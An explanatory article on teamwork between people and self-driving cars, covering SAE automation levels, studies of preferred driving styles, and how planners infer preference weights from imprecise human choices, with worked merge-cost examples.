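# Human-machine teaming in autonomous vehicles: designing for imprecise human perceptions, values and interests

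## What does it mean for people and a self-driving car to work as a team?

In human-machine teaming, people and a machine depend on each other's actions and adjust to each other to get a task done. On the road, the machine is a car whose software steers, brakes and accelerates for some or all of a trip. The people are the driver who supervises it, its passengers, the pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers around it, and the staff who help it remotely.

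Such cars are already in everyday use, in two different forms. Tesla sells a system that steers and controls speed on most kinds of road while the driver watches and stays ready to take over. Waymo, a sister company of Google, has offered taxi rides with nobody at the wheel since 2020, within limited areas. In both cases, software picks the path and speed by comparing numbers, and someone has to set those numbers. People do not think of their wishes about driving as numbers. They say "not so close", brake or flinch, and they may want something else tomorrow. Much of the difficulty in designing these cars is converting such remarks and reactions into numbers.

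### Who the people are and what they have to do

The usual vocabulary for these systems comes from standard J3016, in which SAE International (2021), a standards body for the vehicle industry, sorts driving features into six levels. The levels work better as a description of how the system and the person in the driver's seat divide the work than as a ranking of how advanced a car is, though people often read them as a ranking.

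| Level | What the system does while it is on | What the person in the driver's seat must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | At most one of steering and speed control | Drive, and supervise any help |
| 2 | Steering and speed control together | Watch the road, catch what the system misses, take over at once when necessary |
| 3 | All of the driving, in stated conditions | Stay ready, and take over when the system requests it or something plainly breaks |
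| 4 | All of the driving, in stated conditions, including a safe stop if something goes wrong | Nothing |
| 5 | The same, anywhere a human driver could manage | Nothing |

Most people use "driver assistance" to mean Level 2, but SAE International gives that name to Level 1 and calls Level 2 "partial driving automation". At Level 2, the system keeps the car in its lane and controls its speed, but it recognises only some of what happens on the road, so the driver has to supervise it and watch for the rest. From Level 3 upwards, the SAE standard uses the term "automated driving system" because the software does the whole driving task.

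In a Level 3 car, the user need not watch the road but must respond when the car requests it, much as someone at a desk does not monitor the fire alarm but still gets up when it rings. The car keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. Few Level 3 systems have reached buyers. Mercedes-Benz offered one for motorway traffic jams but removed it from its cars in January 2026 in favour of a Level 2 system.

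At Levels 4 and 5, everyone aboard is a passenger, a user with no part in operating the vehicle. The levels describe features, not whole cars, so a person's role can change during a trip. Someone might drive to the motorway, become a passenger while a Level 4 motorway feature is on, and drive again from the exit.

A remote assistant works for the company that runs a driverless fleet. SAE International gives the example of a car that stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. The assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed. The assistant advises the software, which still does the driving.

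The standard's categories of user don't include other road users. They appear only in a note, as people who create conditions that the car senses, such as a driver who flashes headlamps to encourage overtaking. That makes sense in a document for classifying equipment, but it leaves out much of the teamwork. At a crossing, a pedestrian and an approaching car each have to act on what the other is about to do, even though the pedestrian never agreed to work with the car.

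Kim (2026) objects that the media and the general public now use the engineers' standard for these levels too, while its language takes no account of readers without technical expertise. This matters in practice because a driver who misunderstands a car's level may also misunderstand their own role. The joint international edition, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is under review, so the wording may change.

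### What a machine needs to be a team member

Dividing up the work between a driver and a car does not guarantee that their parts fit together. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) sets out a method for building robots that work alongside people, organised around interdependence, which it defines as the set of complementary relationships that two or more parties rely on to manage the dependencies in a joint activity. Some dependencies are hard, meaning the job cannot go ahead unless they are met. For example, a Level 2 system needs a driver to notice what it cannot recognise. Others are soft, meaning help is optional but improves the work, as when a car warns its driver of a queue beyond the next bend.

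Solving one dependency tends to create another. Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a blind person and a guide dog. The dog makes up for the person's lack of sight, but the person now needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Similarly, a driver who hands over the steering to driver-assistance software gets some rest but now needs to know whether the software has detected the lorry ahead.

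From this the same researchers derive three requirements, each of which runs in both directions between person and machine.

Observability means that each party can see the relevant parts of the other's state and knowledge. Many cars have a display that shows the vehicles they have detected. If the supervising driver sees a motorcycle through the windscreen that is missing from the display, they have a reason to brake.

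Predictability means a party's actions are regular enough for others to plan around. A cyclist who sees a car begin to slow well before a junction can keep pedalling, but if the car sometimes brakes early and sometimes at the last moment, the cyclist has to stop and wait to see whether it will brake.

Directability means that each party can influence what the other does. Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, give the example of Tesla's cars, which let drivers adjust how far the system followed behind other vehicles. How much direction a person can give depends on the level of automation. Under SAE International's definitions, a Level 2 system switches off immediately when the driver asks, while a Level 4 system may delay switching off when a passenger asks.

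Johnson and colleagues warn that too much information can be as big a problem as too little. They say designers should aim to provide enough of each property to support the relationships the task needs. For example, a passenger with no driving duties has little need to be told about every parked car.

### Whether "team" is the right word

Some researchers think that calling people and machines a team overstates their relationship. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* (2023), a review from Johns Hopkins and Northeastern universities, starts from a definition drawn from research on human groups: a team is two or more people who interact dynamically and interdependently toward a common goal that they value. A self-driving car doesn't value anything. According to the review, autonomous systems have "nothing to lose, and nothing to gain", whereas the people in both cars may be hurt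 if a merge goes wrong.

The objection matters in practice because calling the car a teammate could encourage drivers to assume that it cares about them when it does not. We trust a human driver partly because that driver would also be in the crash, and partly because someone who can be hurt has some understanding of what hurts others. Neither reason applies to a machine. The review concludes that people have no basis for confidence that a machine will understand what they want well enough to act in their interest.

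The usual reply is that the word "team" describes mutual dependence and makes no claim about feelings. In Johnson and colleagues' example of a train, the engine supplies the power and the cargo car supplies the room. Neither can deliver the goods alone, though neither has a stake in the delivery. They add that mutual dependence alone is too narrow an account because it leaves out the soft kind of help. On this view, a person and a car count as a team if each one's success depends on what the other does, and whether the design supports that is a factual question.

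There is some evidence that the framing affects behaviour. The review describes an experiment by Walliser and colleagues in which participants worked with either a human or an autonomous system, and treated that partner as either a teammate or a tool to direct. Those in the teammate condition sent significantly more messages about the task, and sent them as readily to machines as to humans. But they sent acknowledgements and comments on performance only to humans.

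Self-driving cars also seem to depend on people even when they are designed not to. In 2019 Johnson and Vera complained that Waymo's design treated people as "inert passengers", and noted that Tesla's cars had been on sale for years while Waymo's had not. That comparison is out of date, since Waymo now runs a driverless service. But a driverless taxi may still need a remote assistant to identify a bag, and it needs other drivers to let it in.

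The reply seems right about the definition, and "team" is an acceptable word in that sense. But the objection is right that a car has no interests of its own. Any concern for the people around it has to come from its design, which for path and speed mostly means a formula.

### From sensors to a score

Suppose a car on a slip road has to join a motorway. Its software works through three stages many times before the merge is over.

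The first is sensing. Cameras produce raw data, as do radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) in many cars. The software turns this data into a list of objects, recording, for example, that a lorry is in the near lane, how far back it is and how fast it is moving.

The software then predicts where each moving object is likely to be over the next few seconds, often giving several possible futures with a probability for each. For example, the lorry will probably hold its speed, but it may slow to make room.

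In the last stage, software called the planner chooses the car's path and speed. In a common design, the planner generates many candidate paths, scores each one against the predictions, and passes the best to the steering, motor and brakes.

The objective function is the formula that produces the score. Engineers write it either as a penalty to minimise or as a reward to maximise. It typically adds up several terms, such as lost time, harsh braking and closeness to other vehicles, each multiplied by a preference weight that sets how much it counts relative to the others. Some developers instead train a single neural network to turn camera images into a path. Training then determines how the car balances saving time against keeping its distance from other vehicles, without anyone setting preference weights by hand.

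SAE International treats the choice of destination as a strategic matter for the user and excludes it from the driving task. An address is a precise instruction, but it doesn't determine which gap in traffic the car should take when merging from a slip road.

A small example shows what does settle it. All the numbers are illustrative. Let the cost of a merge be

cost = delay + w × max(0, 2 − headway)

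where delay is in seconds and headway is time headway, the seconds a car would need to reach the present position of the vehicle ahead. The second term charges the car for every second of headway short of two, and charges nothing once the headway reaches two. The weight w is the number of seconds of delay worth accepting to gain one second of missing headway.

The car can choose between two gaps. Gap A is available now but leaves only 0.8 seconds of headway. Gap B requires a 6-second wait but leaves 2 seconds.

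- Gap A costs 0 + w × (2 − 0.8) = 1.2w.
- Gap B costs 6 + w × 0 = 6.

The two are equal when 1.2w = 6, so w = 5. The car takes gap A if w is 3, because 1.2w is then 3.6, which is less than 6, and waits for gap B if w is 8, because 1.2w is then 9.6. The sensors and predictions are identical in both cases, and each plan is optimal for its weight.

### Why people's signals do not fix the weight

Somebody has to choose w, and the people involved give evidence about it. A supervising driver brakes or presses the accelerator, a passenger complains, another driver sounds the horn, and a remote assistant approves one path over another. Each of these signals can be imprecise in at least four ways, which call for different remedies.

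The first is misperception, where a person is wrong about what is physically there. A passenger whose weight w is 7 would prefer to wait if they saw the gap accurately, because gap A has a penalty of 8.4 and waiting has a penalty of 6. But headway is hard to judge from the back seat. If the passenger sees a headway of 0.8 seconds as 1.4 seconds, gap A appears to have a penalty of 7 × 0.6 = 4.2, and the passenger says to go. Software that assumes the passenger saw the gap correctly will infer that w is below 5, when it is 7.

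Even someone who sees everything correctly may have inconsistent preferences and choose differently on different days. Suppose a commuter takes gap A on Monday and waits for gap B on Thursday, in the same traffic. Monday's choice implies a weight below 5 and Thursday's a weight above 5, so no single weight fits both. Perhaps the commuter was late on Monday, in which case there are two weights and the car has to determine which applies. Perhaps the weight is so close to 5 that the choice was nearly random, or the commuter has no settled preference. Methods for learning w from choices have to make some assumption about which of these explanations is true.

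Passengers' language can also be vague. Suppose a passenger says "don't cut in so close" after the car takes gap A. That suggests a weight above 5, but 6 and 60 both qualify, and at this merge they lead to the same choice. They lead to different choices at the next merge, where the close gap is just as close but waiting would take 20 seconds. With a weight of 6, the penalty for the close gap is 7.2, so the car takes it again, but with a weight of 60 the penalty is 72 and the car waits. The passenger might instead feel that two seconds is too short a target, which would mean changing the 2 in the formula and leaving the weight alone.

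Misjudged risk is the hardest of the four to separate out. The person sees the gap correctly but misjudges how likely a crash is or how bad it would be. The weight can be written as w = v × r, where r is the harm the person believes each missing second of headway brings, and v is how much delay the person would accept to avoid one unit of harm. Suppose a nervous passenger has v = 2 and believes r = 4. The weight is 8, and the passenger wants gap B. If the true value of r is 2, the same concern for safety gives a weight of 4, and gap A. The car can infer only the product from the passenger's choice, so it cannot tell strong caution from a mistaken belief about danger. Even if it could, it would not be obvious which weight to use. Using 4 would serve the passenger's own aims with better information but might leave them frightened, whereas using 8 would respect how dangerous the gap feels to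 them.

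## Do people know how they want to be driven?

An engineer who needs a preference weight for a particular passenger could look at how that person drives instead of what they say. Presumably, someone who leaves long gaps values distance and someone who squeezes into short ones values time. The car could record this behaviour for a few weeks and then drive the same way. Much of the research on teaching cars from human examples assumes people want a car that drives as they do.

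Researchers usually place a person's driving style on a scale from defensive to aggressive, where "aggressive" does not imply anger. A defensive driver keeps longer gaps, brakes earlier and turns more slowly, while an aggressive driver accepts shorter gaps and higher speeds to save time.

### Riding in a copy of one's own driving

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) tested whether people want an autonomous car to drive as they do. In the first session, 15 students each drove a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals along a 9.6-mile track that included tasks such as changing lanes around a slow car. In a later session, they rode as passengers while the simulated car performed some of those tasks in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's, and their own.

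The researchers did not tell the students that one of the styles was theirs. They also changed the scenery, shuffled the order of the tasks and smoothed out some of the car's sideways wobble, so that the students would not recognise their own driving. After each task, the students rated every style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

The researchers compared the styles using a defensiveness score that combined measurements such as time headway and turning speed. The students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own (p = .0121, so a difference at least this large would appear about 1.2% of the time if there were no real difference).

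Most participants thought they were choosing their own style. Depending on the task, 80% to 93% preferred the style they believed was closest to theirs, but 46% to 67% were wrong about which style that was. The defensiveness of the style they took for their own had a correlation of .86 with that of the style they preferred, but only .40 with that of their actual style.

Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. But the students may also have assumed that the driving was like their own because they enjoyed the ride. The experiment cannot rule this out because the students rated both their enjoyment and the similarity to their own driving after the same rides.

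The gap between the students' actual and preferred driving styles also depended on the task, and was significant on only two of the four. When a slowing car forced a lane change, the students on average preferred a more aggressive style than their own. Several had left more room than even the defensive car did, and disliked this when they experienced it as passengers. One said of their own recorded driving, "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably."

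The experiment had only 15 students, 12 of them aged 18 to 24. The p-value comes from about 60 comparisons, roughly four per person, and one person's answers tend to be similar, so the p-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The students could choose only the best of four preset styles, which may not have included the one they wanted. The simulator didn't move, so they couldn't feel the braking or cornering, which may have distorted their sense of speed.

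### Why copying the driver can go wrong

Suppose a woman usually drives with 1.2 seconds of headway, believes she leaves 1.8 seconds, and wants 1.8 seconds when she is a passenger. If the car's maker asks whether she would like the car to drive as she does, she honestly says yes. The car then measures her driving accurately, copies the 1.2 seconds, and follows more closely than she wants.

Better measurement would not solve this problem, because she wants a different weight as a passenger than the one she uses when driving. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the objective function that best explains someone's observed behaviour, would recover the weight behind her driving.

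The variation between tasks is also a problem for cars that offer one style setting, such as a choice between "calm" and "sporty". A setting that makes the car more cautious everywhere would not suit a passenger who wants a long gap behind a lorry on the motorway but gets impatient when the car hesitates at a junction. Basu and colleagues found that the difference between the students' own driving style and the style they preferred changed significantly with the task (p = .0101).

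Evidence from real roads supports this. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier recordings of people using a system that controls the car's speed. Individual drivers consistently corrected the system in a few curves on their commutes and left it alone in similar ones.

### Where other studies agree and disagree

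A larger survey supports the main finding. In *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?*, Craig and Nojoumian asked 352 people how they drive and how they would expect a self-driving car to drive, and scored the answers from 0 (cautious) to 1 (aggressive). The average score was .482 for people's own driving and .381 for the car they wanted.

Both scores are self-reports, so the survey compares how people want a car to drive with how they believe they drive. The students in Basu's study mostly preferred the style they believed was their own, whereas the survey's respondents wanted a more cautious one. The four preset styles in Basu's study may have been too few to reveal such a modest gap. People may also ask for more caution when they imagine a ride than when they take one.

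The gap was not significant among respondents who said they trust or somewhat trust the technology. Craig and Nojoumian conclude that these people would want a car that drives as they do. That is possible, but failing to detect a difference in part of a sample is weak evidence that no difference exists.

In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Shah, Weber and Luedtke had 14 participants drive a simulator themselves and also adjust an automated car's driving with an on-screen control, rather than choose from a few presets. The participants' settings produced lower speeds, smoother acceleration and larger following distances than their own driving. The sample was again small, but this result is harder to attribute to a narrow choice of styles.

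Newman's *What humans want, in an automated vehicle* describes a University of Michigan study in which more than 440 drivers took a personality questionnaire and then watched videos filmed from the front seat of an automated car. They felt safer when the car seemed agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable, even if they scored low on those traits themselves. This is evidence against simply matching the car's personality to the user's, although the participants only watched videos and did not ride in the car.

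The main contrary evidence comes from a study of 42 Mercedes-Benz employees driving real cars on a motorway near Stuttgart (Vasile, Seitz and colleagues, 2023, *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics*). The employees drove the outward half of the route as they usually did. On the return half, the researchers told them to demonstrate how they would want a Level 3 car to drive. On a scale from 0 (very defensive) to 1 (very aggressive), their usual driving averaged .38 and their demonstrations .36, not a significant difference.

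The employees then rode as passengers in a second car with a defensive style, which averaged .18. A safety driver sat at the wheel, and the researchers presented the car's Level 2 system as a Level 3 one. Employees whose own driving resembled the car's rated its comfort at 2.26 on average, on a scale from −3 to 3. Those who normally drove more aggressively than the car were slightly less comfortable, with an average rating of 1.83. How safe the employees felt was not significantly related to the size of the mismatch between their driving and the car's.

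This weakens the claim that everyone wants a more defensive car, but it does not show that people want a car that drives as they do. People trying to demonstrate a style they would like as passengers may fall back on their habits, because they are still the ones driving. The test car was also so cautious that no employee experienced a car that drove more aggressively than they did.

The studies also differ on how well people know their own driving style. In the Mercedes-Benz sample, self-descriptions matched measured driving fairly well, with a rank correlation of .49. *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior* (Haselberger, Schick and Müller, 2024) measured 62 people driving a real car on rural roads and found only modest correlations between their questionnaire answers and their driving. A reasonable reading is that people can often say whether they are calm or sporty drivers but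 can't translate that into the values a planner needs, such as headway in seconds or speed in metres per second.

At Level 2, drivers have to supervise the car while judging its driving style. In *Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation* (Sajednia, Akash and colleagues, 2022), people used a Level 2 system in a simulator while its style changed. Trust played an important part in which style they preferred and whether they took over. Their preferences also correlated with the traffic scenario and how aggressively the car was already driving. A driver who takes over may therefore distrust the car in that situation rather than dislike its style in general.

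### Does being in control change the speed people accept?

One explanation for the gap between how people drive and how they want to be driven is that people accept more risk when they feel in control. In *The effect of perceived control on risk taking*, Horswill and McKenna (1999) showed video simulations of driving to 96 drivers, asking half to imagine they were driving and half to imagine they were passengers. Those who imagined driving chose significantly faster speeds. Horswill and McKenna suggest that an illusion of control makes people feel safer at the wheel than they are.

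The two groups did not, however, differ significantly in following distance, in the gaps they would accept in traffic, or in overtaking. If the result holds for automated cars, copying a user's speed would be a bigger mistake than copying their headway, though that isn't what Shah and colleagues found in their simulator.

People also differ in how much they like being in control. Hammond and Horswill found in *The influence of desire for control on drivers' risk-taking behaviour* that drivers with a high desire for control intended to drive faster and would pull out into smaller gaps. How these people drive may be an especially poor guide to how they want to be driven, although the experiment did not test that.

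Watching a video is a weak substitute for being in a car. *The role of control in risk perception on rural roads* (2020) compared 13 people who drove a 180 km route with 10 who rode it as passengers and a third group who only observed the road. The drivers rated the risk lowest, which is consistent with an illusion of control, and the observers rated it highest.

An experiment on a test track produced the opposite result for speed. In *Assessment of Speed Choice During High Speed Horizontal Curves*, Dow, Brennan and Parkinson (2018) put 25 people in the passenger seat of a van and asked them to indicate the highest speed at which they felt comfortable. At first, a driver took each curve at a fixed speed, and the passenger pressed a pedal if they wanted to slow down. Later, the passengers had their own accelerator and brake pedals, which sent beeps to the driver's earphone, and the driver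 adjusted the speed to match.

On the tighter curve, 18 of the 25 had been comfortable at the fixed speed but chose a slower one when they could set it themselves. Dow and colleagues also compared their results with an earlier study of 117 passengers who had no control over speed. In that study, half the responses indicated discomfort at about 50 mph. The people who controlled the van chose about 42 mph on average.

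Some of the difference between those two studies may come from the vehicles. The van was 21 years old and lurched when it changed gear, whereas the earlier study used a saloon car. But the vehicle can't explain why the same people, in the same van, chose slower speeds than they had tolerated. Dow and colleagues suggest that the participants felt more responsible for their safety once they controlled the speed.

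The two tasks also measured different things. A passenger who doesn't press the pedal has accepted a speed, which is weaker than choosing it. Designers face the same ambiguity when a passenger sits quietly in a driverless taxi, because the passenger may like the speed or may just not mind it enough to complain.

### How preferences shift with experience

Riders' preferences may also change after they have seen what a car can do. Vasile and colleagues found that trust rose from 3.47 before the automated motorway ride to 3.64 after it, on a five-point scale. The increase was small but significant, and it did not depend on whether the car's driving style resembled the rider's own.

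Passengers' comfort can change within a single ride. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), participants continuously rated their comfort as an automated car drove in a calm or a dynamic style, sometimes with a pedestrian in its way. The dynamic ride with the pedestrian was the most uncomfortable, but in the calm style the pedestrian had no effect on minimum comfort. Comfort in the calm style dipped slightly as the car approached the pedestrian and generally rose after the car stopped. Some participants said the timely braking increased their trust.

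Craig and Nojoumian suggest that people who trust the technology want a car that drives more like they do. If so, riders might ask for a less cautious car as they get used to it. But Craig and Nojoumian surveyed people only once, so their results can't show that anyone's preference changed. Over 12 runs on the test track, Dow and colleagues found no sign that people's comfortable speeds changed with practice. A cautious setting may suit a first ride, but these studies don't show how quickly the car should become less cautious.

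### What people say, choose and later endorse

Much of the disagreement between these studies arises because they measure different things and call them all preferences. A stated preference is what someone says they want, as in a survey. A revealed preference is what their behaviour suggests they want, such as when they press a pedal or pick a setting. An endorsed preference is one they still stand by after experiencing the result and understanding how it came about.

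When employees in the Mercedes-Benz study demonstrated how they wanted to be driven, they drove much as they always did. But after riding in the more defensive car, 26 of the 42 chose its style as their only preference or one of several. A designer who had relied on the demonstrations would have built a car that drove more aggressively than many of them liked.

Schwager and colleagues tested what happens when a car acts on revealed preferences. In a moving simulator, 43 regular users of driver assistance tried a system that controlled speed. One version always drove the same way. The other adjusted its speed at each point on the route based on where the driver had previously pressed a pedal or changed the set speed.

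The drivers corrected the ordinary version for about 55% of the driving time and the adaptive one for 23%. Average satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5. Everyone used the ordinary version first, so some of the improvement may reflect practice.

When the researchers asked only about speed, 40 of the 43 drivers preferred the adaptive version. But six gave it a lower overall satisfaction score than the ordinary one, and several drivers said this was mainly because it didn't show why it was changing speed. The display might show a limit and a set speed of 70 km/h while the car drove faster or slower because of something the driver had done on an earlier lap. These drivers liked the new speeds and had in effect chosen them, but they did not endorse the system that produced them.

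The adaptive version also learned from accidental corrections, which the drivers found irritating to undo. Schwager and colleagues propose that a car should sort corrections by their likely cause and learn only from those a driver makes consistently over several trips. This would filter out a slip of the foot, but not a habit the driver regrets, such as speeding up on the same stretch every morning because they leave home late.

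## How can a car learn preferences from inconsistent choices?

A car that learns from its driver's corrections needs a method for turning behaviour into preference weights. The usual method, inverse reinforcement learning, reverses the planner's task by starting with paths that someone has driven and looking for an objective function that would give them a low cost. The name comes from reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, so researchers in this field tend to write about rewards instead of costs.

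### From recorded driving to weights

Engineers first choose features, which are measurable properties of a path that might matter to someone. Common features are acceleration, jerk (how quickly acceleration changes) and distance from other cars. The merge example had two features, seconds of delay and seconds of missing headway. The software then only has to find the weights.

The software finds the weights by repeated adjustment. Suppose a driver's recorded merges average 3 seconds of delay and 0.3 seconds of missing headway (all numbers in this merge example, here and below, are illustrative). The software fixes the weight on delay at 1, starts with w, the weight on missing headway, at 3, and plans the same merges. Its plans average only 1 second of delay but 0.9 seconds of missing headway, so it is cutting in closer than the driver did. It raises w, then plans and compares again. If the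 new plans leave more room than the driver left, it lowers w. It stops when the averages match.

Matching the driver's averages is enough because the cost is a weighted sum of the features. Two sets of merges with the same average delay and the same average missing headway have the same average cost, whatever the driver's true weights are. The car then does as well as the driver by the driver's own standard, provided the list of features is complete.

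The true weights may be impossible to recover. Any w above 5 explains a choice of gap B, and if every weight is zero, all paths score the same and any behaviour counts as optimal. Many versions of the method get round this by assuming people take better-scoring paths more often than worse ones, rather than always taking the best.

*A Study on Learning and Simulating Personalized Car-Following Driving Style* (2022) reviews how researchers have applied this method to driving. Abbeel and Ng used it to learn five driving styles in a motorway simulation. Kuderer and colleagues (2015) used recordings of real motorway driving to learn a separate style for each user. The driving their method produced for two users differed in average acceleration and jerk, and they concluded that a car can learn distinct styles for different people. This is evidence that the method can tell two drivers apart, but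 it doesn't show that either would want to ride in a car that drove in the style learned from them. Basu and colleagues found that people often prefer a more defensive style than their own.

### Asking people to compare two drives

A car can learn preferences by showing people two possible drives and asking which they prefer, instead of watching them drive. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) proposed this in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* for cases where people can't demonstrate what they want, such as an aggressive manoeuvre that is hard to perform. People can also usually say which of two drives they like better, even though they struggle to give a drive a numerical score.

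Each question in their driving test showed one traffic situation and two paths the person's car might take through it. The objective function had five features: keeping away from the road's edges, staying in lane, speed, pointing along the road, and distance from the other car.

The drawback is that each answer gives the car at most one bit of information, the amount in a yes-or-no answer. Ten answers can distinguish at most 1,024 possible objective functions, and only if every question halves the remaining candidates and the person never makes a mistake. People make mistakes, so the car also needs a rule for how much to trust each answer.

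### How much should one choice count?

The noisy-choice model supplies that rule. It assumes that people usually choose the better option but err more often when the options are close in value. For two options A and B, the probability of choosing B is

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(cost A − cost B)))

where β (beta) stands for how reliable the person is. If β is 0, the person chooses at random. If β is very large, they almost always pick the cheaper option. If the two options cost the same, the probability is one half whatever β is.

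At the merge, gap A has a penalty of 1.2w and gap B has a penalty of 6. Suppose the car has narrowed w to 3 or 8, considers both equally likely, and then sees the passenger choose gap B.

| | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing gap B if w = 3 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| Chance of choosing gap B if w = 8 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Probability that w = 8 after one choice of gap B | 0.92 | 0.67 |

The last row comes from Bayes' rule. Both weights start out equally probable, so the probability of w = 8 after the choice is the chance of that choice under w = 8 divided by the sum of its chances under both weights. For β = 1, that is 0.97 / (0.97 + 0.08) = 0.92.

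The passenger did the same thing in both columns, so the conclusions differ only because the engineers assumed different levels of reliability. With β at 0.25, the passenger would have to choose gap B four times in a row before the car was as confident as it was after one choice with β at 1.

The model can also be applied to the commuter who took gap A on Monday and waited for gap B on Thursday. If β is 1 and the only candidates are 3 and 8, the probability that w = 3 is 0.75. Under either weight, one of the two choices must have been a mistake. Waiting when w is 3 adds 2.4 units of cost, while taking the close gap when w is 8 adds 3.6, and the smaller mistake is more likely. If the engineers add w = 5 as a third candidate, equally likely at the start, its probability rises to 0.71, because both gaps have the same cost at that weight and neither choice is surprising.

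The noisy-choice model tends to treat inconsistent choices as a sign that a person is nearly indifferent between the options. Because it has only one weight, it cannot represent a commuter who clearly wanted different things on the two days.

Engineers therefore need a good value for β, the reliability setting. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) compared a default of β = 1 with a value fitted to the simulated person, and found that the setting matters when people err in the way the noisy-choice model assumes. To fit β for a real passenger, however, the car has to ask more questions so that it can see how often the person's answers to similar questions disagree.

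### Choosing the next question

Each answer contains so little information that the car needs to choose its questions carefully. Suppose again that w is either 3 or 8, which makes gap A as bad as a wait of 3.6 or 9.6 seconds. Asking the passenger to choose between gap A and a 6-second wait separates the two weights well. If the wait were 20 seconds, the question would be almost useless, because the passenger would take the gap under either weight.

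Sadigh and colleagues turned this into a procedure in which software treats every possible combination of weights as a point in a space. Each answer makes the points on one side of a dividing line less likely, and the software searches for the question that will eliminate the most space whichever answer the person gives. It constructs the traffic situation and both paths itself, within the limits of how cars can move, instead of picking from a library of clips, so it can ask about situations that a driver would rarely meet.

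Sadigh and colleagues first tested this on a simulated person whose true weights they knew. The software's estimates came closer to those weights than they did with randomly generated questions or questions from a fixed set, and they were close to correct after 200 questions. In the user study, each person answered only ten questions, and the software started from a ready-made estimate. Participants preferred the learned drive to altered versions of it, but most ended up with very similar weights, which the researchers attributed to the limits of their features and simulator. The study therefore suggests that the method can find a reasonable driving style, but not that it can find a personal one.

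*APReL* (2021), which describes a software library for this kind of learning, reports that later researchers found the rule for choosing questions ill-posed and identified cases where it fails. For example, the rule favours questions whose two answers are equally likely. If the car shows two identical paths, the passenger will pick each half the time, so the question gets a perfect score even though the answer reveals nothing about their preferences.

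*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) fixes this by also considering how hard a question is for the person. A good question has an answer that the car cannot predict but the passenger can easily give. Two paths fail this test if they are identical or if the passenger can barely tell them apart. The trade-off is that close comparisons would often give the most precise estimate of a weight.

The car can also ask fewer questions if it starts from demonstrations. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, note that good demonstrations are hard to get and that comparisons are a slow way to learn an objective function with many weights. They use demonstrations for a rough first estimate and comparisons to refine it. This makes sense if people drive roughly as they want to be driven. If a passenger drives much more boldly than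 they want the car to, the first estimate is off and the car has to use some of its questions to correct it.

### When mistakes have a pattern

The noisy-choice model treats mistakes as random, so they should average out over many choices. If the mistakes always go in the same direction, they will not, and more data can lead the car to assign a higher probability to the wrong preferences.

Suppose the passenger who sees a headway of 0.8 seconds as 1.4 seconds now has a weight of 8. Gap A then seems to carry a penalty of 4.8, less than the penalty for waiting, and with β at 1 they will choose it about 77% of the time. If they face the merge ten times and choose gap A eight times, software that assumes they see gaps accurately will calculate odds of more than ten billion to one in favour of w = 3 over the true w = 8. Lowering β to 0.25 reduces the odds to about 150 to one, still in favour of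 the wrong weight.

If the software accounted for the 0.6 seconds that this passenger adds to every headway, the same ten choices would favour w = 8 by about 34 to one. Someone with a weight of 3 who saw gap A as nearly long enough would hardly ever wait for gap B, but this passenger waited twice.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied this problem more generally. They used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true objective function, so they could not have checked the software's estimates against it. They gave the simulated people biases such as optimism, short-sightedness, loss aversion and an exaggerated sense of control, then measured how well software could infer what each one wanted.

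When the software treated a systematic bias as random noise, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. When it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength, it did better than the noisy-choice model. Chan and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that a biased person can reveal more than a perfectly rational one if the software models the bias correctly. In one of their driving examples, a rational driver merges and stays in the lane whether or not they care much about speed. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the right if they care about speed and stays put if they don't, so their behaviour shows whether they want to go faster.

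That is useful only if the car knows what the bias is. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that real people have a mixture of biases, some still undiscovered. Fitting β does not solve the problem either. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* found that for simulated optimists, a fitted β did about as well as the default, and results got worse as the optimism grew.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) offers a more hopeful result. In its simulations, small errors in the model of the person did not lead to large errors in the inferred objective function, as long as the model met certain conditions. This is compatible with Chan and colleagues' findings, because the most damaging biases were not small. A passenger with a weight of 8 who misread the 0.8-second gap by only 0.1 seconds would still choose gap B 94% of the time, and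 the software would soon infer the right weight.

The model of the person therefore seems worth improving even if it never becomes perfect. Improving it is difficult because an unusual preference and a mistaken perception can produce the same choices. A car could measure perception separately, such as by asking passengers to estimate headways that its sensors have already measured, but few passengers would tolerate many such questions.

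### When the formula leaves something out

Behaviour can also look inconsistent because the objective function lacks a feature that the person cares about. Suppose a passenger has a weight of 8 behind lorries, which block their view, and a weight of 3 behind cars. If the software has no feature for the type of vehicle ahead, the passenger will seem to wait at some merges and not at others that look the same in its data. The software will probably estimate a weight of around 5 and treat the passenger as unreliable. The car will then follow lorries too closely and hang back from cars, and asking more questions of the same sort won't help.

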